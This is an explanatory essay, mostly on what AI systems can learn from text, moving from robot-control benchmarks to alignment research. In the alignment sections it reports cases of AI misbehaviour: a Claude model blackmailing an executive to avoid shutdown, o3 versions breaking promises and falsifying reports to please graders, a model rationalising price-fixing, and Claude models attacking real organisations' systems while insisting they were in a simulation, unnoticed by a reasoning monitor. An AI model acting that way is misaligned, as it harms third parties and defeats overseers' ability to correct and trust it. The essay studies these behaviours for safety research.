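Text is probably least useful for learning to move a body, because so much of the skill is hard to put into words. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of general models on simulated robots. In one test, a model controlled a robot arm in a kitchen and had to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. It chose each movement of the hand and then received new images and force readings. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. MolmoAct, a model trained for robots, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to the robotics site Understanding Robots.

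The researchers then had MolmoAct propose each movement and let the general model accept, change or replace it. Every general model did much better than it had alone but worse than MolmoAct alone, often because it overrode a good proposal. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, some general models helped, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

Robot models like MolmoAct learn largely by imitation. Google built an early one, RT-2, by taking a language model that could process images and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Such demonstrations include camera images and the gripper's exact movements, which written accounts lack. So the advantage of robot models over general models also comes from better records, in this case of movements that people or machines performed for them.

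A general model can fail to control a robot because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but issues commands too slowly. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands per second, and Anthropic's team found that models produce only 0.2 to 0.4, even without reasoning. The researchers paused the simulator between commands, so slowness can't explain the failures they recorded. When the models instead wrote control programs, several kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

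Much of the remaining difficulty was in locating objects. Researchers gave the models a cursor that returned the name and distance of the object at any point they chose in the camera image. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%, so its first score had understated its knowledge of how to move plates. Depth maps and other extra images mostly didn't help. In a real office, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin in front of a robot dog, judged it to be out of the way, and walked the robot into it.

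A model's performance also depends on its control software. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve, an independent tester, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. New software let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It then succeeded in all ten attempts instead of five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

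The same article covers a humanoid benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine frontier models wrote code to move a simulated robot through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and Astra also got them for playing a toy piano.

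No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once. They lacked a way to turn the word "fragile" into the right amount of force, which people mostly learn from handling dishes.

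But general models are improving quickly. Robocurve's success rate for putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra, which came out three months later. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models. Understanding Robots found that Astra ranked first because it did well on tasks that reward general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled with precise work such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the specialised models did better.

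These gains are hard to attribute to text alone, because developers had already trained on much of the public web before them, while image training and RL have continued to expand. Speed is still a serious limit. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised model took about seven seconds.

### What acting cannot teach

Training a robot by trial and error in the real world is slow and breaks things, so developers often use simulators. But a model trained in a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, which may not match the real world. Understanding Robots describes how Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation in which people always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference had a huge effect on performance. Another company's robot could walk on almost every surface but failed on one very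 rough carpet, so the team bought a lot of carpets.

A simulator contains only the causes that its designers thought of or learned from someone else, so it is also a second-hand account. Sutton and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" for related reasons. Patel, presenting Sutton's case, described the environments in which developers train language models as "human furnished playgrounds", built to teach particular skills. A model that practises customer service with a simulated customer learns customer behaviour as the designers, or another language model, represent it.

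Learning from real actions also has limits. An agent learns only about the things it can change, like the agent that could flip the building's main switch but not the relays. Many important effects are also rare or slow to appear. Suppose a drug raises the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual standards, a trial would need to follow about 7,700 patients in each group for ten years, however fast the AI system running it could reason.

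Some experiments would be wrong to run, such as assigning people at random to smoke for 30 years to find out whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers instead established the link by comparing smokers with non-smokers, studying how the risk changed with the number of cigarettes, and testing tobacco tar on animals. Other experiments are impossible. A central bank can raise interest rates, but it can't run the same economy again without the rise, and nobody can return to 1914 to see whether the war would have started without the assassination in Sarajevo.

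In these subjects, people look for events that happened to resemble experiments, such as a government introducing a policy in one region but not in its neighbour, or a lottery deciding who gets a place at a school. Finding these events requires wide knowledge of what has happened and what else was going on at the time, and most of that knowledge exists only in writing.

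## What follows for aligning AI systems?

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Training on human text seems to make this easier, because the model picks up human habits along with human knowledge. For example, a model that learned medicine from what doctors wrote also learned how doctors behave, including what they refuse to do. Researchers disagree about how much of this advantage remains after developers train the model further with reinforcement learning.

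### Why imitation might be safer

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to raise money. A model that has read thousands of accounts of fundraising will suggest a raffle, a sponsored run or a letter to past donors. Blackmailing a billionaire might raise more, but hardly anyone describes it as a way to fund a hospital, so the model is unlikely to propose it even if the hospital doesn't rule it out. The hospital's staff can also understand the plan and notice a bad step, because people have made similar plans before.

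A system that learns only from a score needs someone to choose the right score. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares a badly chosen score to the wish of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn into gold and lost his food and his daughter. If the hospital's system learned by trial and error and earned a point for every dollar, training would favour blackmail whenever it brought in money.

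Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems that might work like brains, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that people don't learn the way models do in pretraining. Byrnes calls pretraining the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because the model learns to write the kind of text it sees. By contrast, someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but she has a reason to join it only if she already wants some. According to Byrnes, people copy one another because they want to, and this desire comes from the brain's own reward signals.

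A pretrained model copies people without needing a desire to do so. Most people who write kindly aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that copies them probably isn't either. For this reason Byrnes, like many researchers, doubts that the chatbots of the time were secretly scheming. He worries about systems that would learn to act by reinforcement learning alone, because they would understand what people want without wanting them to have it.

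Byrnes attributes about 99% of current models' competence to imitation and illustrates this with invented numbers. An untrained network might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Pretraining might raise the chance to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining then accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings between 1 in 10⁵⁰ and 30%, or 95%. But the other eight doublings multiply the chance by 300. If later training can do that for a correct proof, it could also do it for a bad habit that pretraining had made rare. A model can therefore get nearly all its skill from imitation and still behave very differently from the people it imitated.

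Byrnes concedes that imitation is an imperfect safeguard. Users have talked chatbots out of their rules, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and much of the training text is fiction. Critics object that he leaves out an option between copying people and pursuing a score by any means. A model that starts with decent values could use them to judge what it learns next, much as social instincts guide what people learn. This works only if the early values last, and there is some evidence that they do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites research in which language models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining.

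### What reinforcement learning selects

Byrnes expects RL to erode the advantage by selecting for whatever behaviour succeeds. Suppose that of every 100 behaviours a pretrained model might show, 60 are always decent, 2 are decent until cheating helps them succeed, and 38 are rude or incoherent. Human raters mark down the 38 but can't tell the 60 from the 2, so the ratio between those stays at 30 to 1. RL on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success, however the model achieves it. If cheating succeeds 1.5 times as often as decent behaviour, and each round of training multiplies a behaviour's share in proportion to its success rate, cheating outnumbers decency by almost two to one after ten rounds. Byrnes notes that models could cheat in early RL partly because the training environments had bugs, which developers can fix. He doesn't know whether they can remove the pressure to cheat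 entirely.

Selection can also spread traits that nobody rewards. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem. In four of them it boasts that its code is flawless, and three of those four pass the tests. Two of the other six pass. If training keeps only the five that passed, boasting rises from 40% of attempts to 60%, although the tests don't check for it. Biologists use the *Price equation* to calculate this kind of change. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with success divided by average success, which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial model trained with GRPO, controlling how strongly a trait was correlated with good actions. The trait never affected the score, but it became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it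 was negative. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a related result for training in a *sandbox*, an artificial environment. If selection in the sandbox depends only on success at the task, it favours an agent that always puts the task first. This holds whatever objectives its designers gave it, because selection acts only on what the agent does.

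More varied training may not produce better-behaved models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

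To see why, suppose that training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there could contribute to all 1,000, and so could the general habit of asking what the grader will check. If those successes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick can contribute to only about 10, while the general habit can still contribute to all of them. Using an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* likewise found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

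Varied training should favour general habits, and both doing what the user meant and doing what the grader rewards are general. The two lead to different behaviour when a grader rewards something the user didn't want, so which habit a model learns depends a lot on how often graders make mistakes.

### Whom does the model try to please?

A model that tries to do the job well and a model that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. We can't tell them apart by watching them, just as we couldn't tell from the patient files whether a drug worked or did nothing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore intervenes on what models believe about their graders.

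They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of machine-written documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewards a certain coding style, such as single quotation marks, and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If the first copy then uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the leaders'. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. They had to cover both parties because, in early trials, a model trained on one party's preference also attributed it to the others.

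The researchers first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed on the other two.

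In one of these tests, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. This time the documents were about honesty, and described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the model had learned that the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
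|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in it. The gap also widened on a second test, where the model could falsify a report. A separate experiment found a similar effect in models trained by RL to cheat on tests. Belief about the grader changed how often a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed one coding habit by 86 points, compared with 33 points for the original model.

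These were intermediate versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released, and most of the tests involved coding. The experiment covers only one company's RL run, so it doesn't show that RL always has this effect. Still, the effect appeared during the training of a leading commercial model, and Højmark and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents.

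A reward-seeking model may behave well only while it expects someone to grade it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such systems are easier to defend against than schemers with long-term plans, because their copies generally don't share a goal and many would settle for modest concessions. But it warns that vastly superhuman versions would pose an enormous risk of escaping human control.

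The experiments also bear on the claim that imitation makes a model's plans readable. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, a version took actions aimed at the grader without mentioning it. Reading a model's reasoning reveals a lot, but that alone would miss some of these cases.

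### Values learned second-hand

People write about values mostly to profess them, to argue about them or to excuse what they did. On the lost wallet, one writer says that of course you should hand it in, another asks whether a starving man may keep it, and a third explains that the owner was obviously rich. Pretraining teaches a model to continue all three. A user who asks the model to act on human values hasn't specified which of the three it should follow.

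Professed values are probably the best of the three. Most people would rather have an assistant that hands in the wallet than one that keeps it as often as people do, so in this case it helps that people profess better values than they act on. But professed values are general, and hard decisions involve balancing several of them. A nurse deciding how much to tell a frightened patient weighs honesty against kindness in a few seconds and seldom writes down how she did it. A model can therefore learn both principles from text and still have few examples of how to balance them.

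A model also learns from text how to make excuses for its actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing during a simulated business test, although it had previously described price-fixing as unethical. Asking a model about its values therefore tests what it says it values, which it learns best from text, rather than whether it acts on those values.

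Researchers in *value learning* suggest that AI systems should infer what people want from their choices, and remain uncertain about the answer. This avoids relying on what people say they value, but it runs into the same problem as the patient files. Suppose a woman plays roulette every Friday and loses money. She may enjoy the game and know the odds, or she may want to get rich and misjudge them. Both explanations fit every bet she has made. A system that assumed she was rational would conclude that she is happy to pay for the fun. Language models tend to make this kind of assumption. In the gambling experiments, the strongest ones overestimated how rational people are. As with the drug, an intervention would help. If someone explained the odds to her and she stopped playing, the second explanation would become much more likely.

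Designers also have to decide how a system should weigh people's wishes against its task. *Alignment by Socialization* describes three options: designers can prescribe the action in advance, fix in advance how much each objective counts, or let the system learn the balance from experience. The first two are difficult because designers rarely know how often each kind of action will be rewarded in the situations the system will face. The third lets the system learn this, but the people who respond to it become its graders, and a system can learn to please graders without serving them well.

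Byrnes's example of the queue also suggests that a system could work out exactly what the roulette player wants and still have no motive to help her. A pretrained model may get some of that motive along with the knowledge, since it learned to write as helpful people write, but a system trained only by RL would have to get it from the score.

### What models read about AI

A model also learns about AI from what people have written about it. Novels, films and forum debates often feature machines that deceive their makers to avoid being switched off. A chatbot trained to play "an AI assistant" might base that character's behavior on those stories.

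Anthropic believes this happened to Claude. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*, the model used blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Training after pretraining had not corrected the tendency, because nearly all of Claude's alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, with no tasks that involved using tools. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that, in unfamiliar situations, Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic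 story and acts as pretraining led it to expect an AI to act.

This is a company's diagnosis of one model family, and it is hard to verify without training the same model on different text. Tice and colleagues did this with smaller models, training several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained each version on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one version, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept it and added machine-written articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the text added for one version and well in the text added for the other.

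They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. They held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

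| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only weakly preferred the aligned action, and the bad examples removed that preference. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. They also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Many showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, which a model that had read almost nothing about AI could not have learned.

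The difference shrank after fine-tuning but didn't disappear. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may correct a tendency more easily if the model has already learned it clearly. Training on the good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without pretraining a new model from scratch.

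There is strong evidence that text about AI changes how a model answers questions about AI, but weaker evidence about how the model would act. The models tested were too small for long tasks with tools, and choosing between two described actions is closer to stating a value than to acting on one. The fine-tuning also did not include RL on tasks with checkable answers, the kind of training in which o3 came to favour its grader.

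Anthropic's experience suggests that similar text can help a large model that does carry out tasks. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the company trained Claude on stories of AIs behaving admirably and on documents about its constitution, the statement of principles Anthropic writes for Claude. Demonstrations of good behaviour worked better combined with the principles behind them than alone. Claude models have not blackmailed anyone in these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the tests are now well known, and a model might behave better because it recognised one.

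### When the description is false

Models also rely on second-hand accounts when they work, because a prompt describes their environment and what they may do. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models were taking part in security exercises, and their prompts wrongly described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to the systems of real organisations.

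Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. The researchers later showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the exercise. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence but discounted it during the task.

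Mythos 5 may have trusted the description it was given more than its own observations, or it may have used the description as an excuse to continue. To test this, the researchers replayed parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. This favours the second explanation, because a model acting only on a mistaken belief should have become more cautious as its confidence in that belief fell. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that account and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

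Other Claude models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

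These incidents illustrate how a model can hold on to a false description, but they don't show that learning from text causes this. People also explain away smoke when they have been told that a fire alarm is a drill. Anthropic found no single cause for the models' behavior. This kind of biased reasoning did not become more common during the RL runs Anthropic examined, and adding alignment exercises to RL reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

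The incidents also weaken the case for readable plans. Anthropic tested a program that reads models' reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning was clear, but it led the program to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Better knowledge and the wrong goal

A more accurate picture of its surroundings might have stopped Mythos 5 sooner. The theorems on robust agents support the general point, since they show that an agent must learn what causes what to cope well with changing conditions. But success in these theorems is defined by a score, and they hold even if the score rewards the wrong behavior.

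Suppose a hospital scores an AI system on the share of treated patients who recover, but the drug does nothing and recovery depends on a hidden trait. If the system treats patients at random, half of them recover. If it learns that the trait causes recovery and finds a way to detect it, it can treat only the patients who have it, which raises its score to 90% without helping anyone. A system that aimed to cure people could use the same knowledge to abandon the drug and look for one that works.

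Knowledge about graders can also be both useful and harmful. During RL, the grader is one of the causes of a model's score, so a model that keeps scoring well as graders change has probably learned something about graders. That knowledge helps it understand what people are asking for when they set a test, but the late version of o3 also needed such knowledge to break its promise when it believed the grader would reward doing so.

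Keeping a model ignorant is a poor solution, because a system that doesn't know the drug is useless will go on prescribing it. Developers can instead try to establish good aims before RL makes a model more capable, since RL selects from the tendencies a model already has. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which enters later training with values close to the intended ones may be less likely to acquire a wrong goal early and then hide it, but they didn't test this. Researchers could test it directly by giving larger versions of their models the same RL, then using the method of Højmark and colleagues to check whether the models that had read about well-behaved AIs side with the grader less often.
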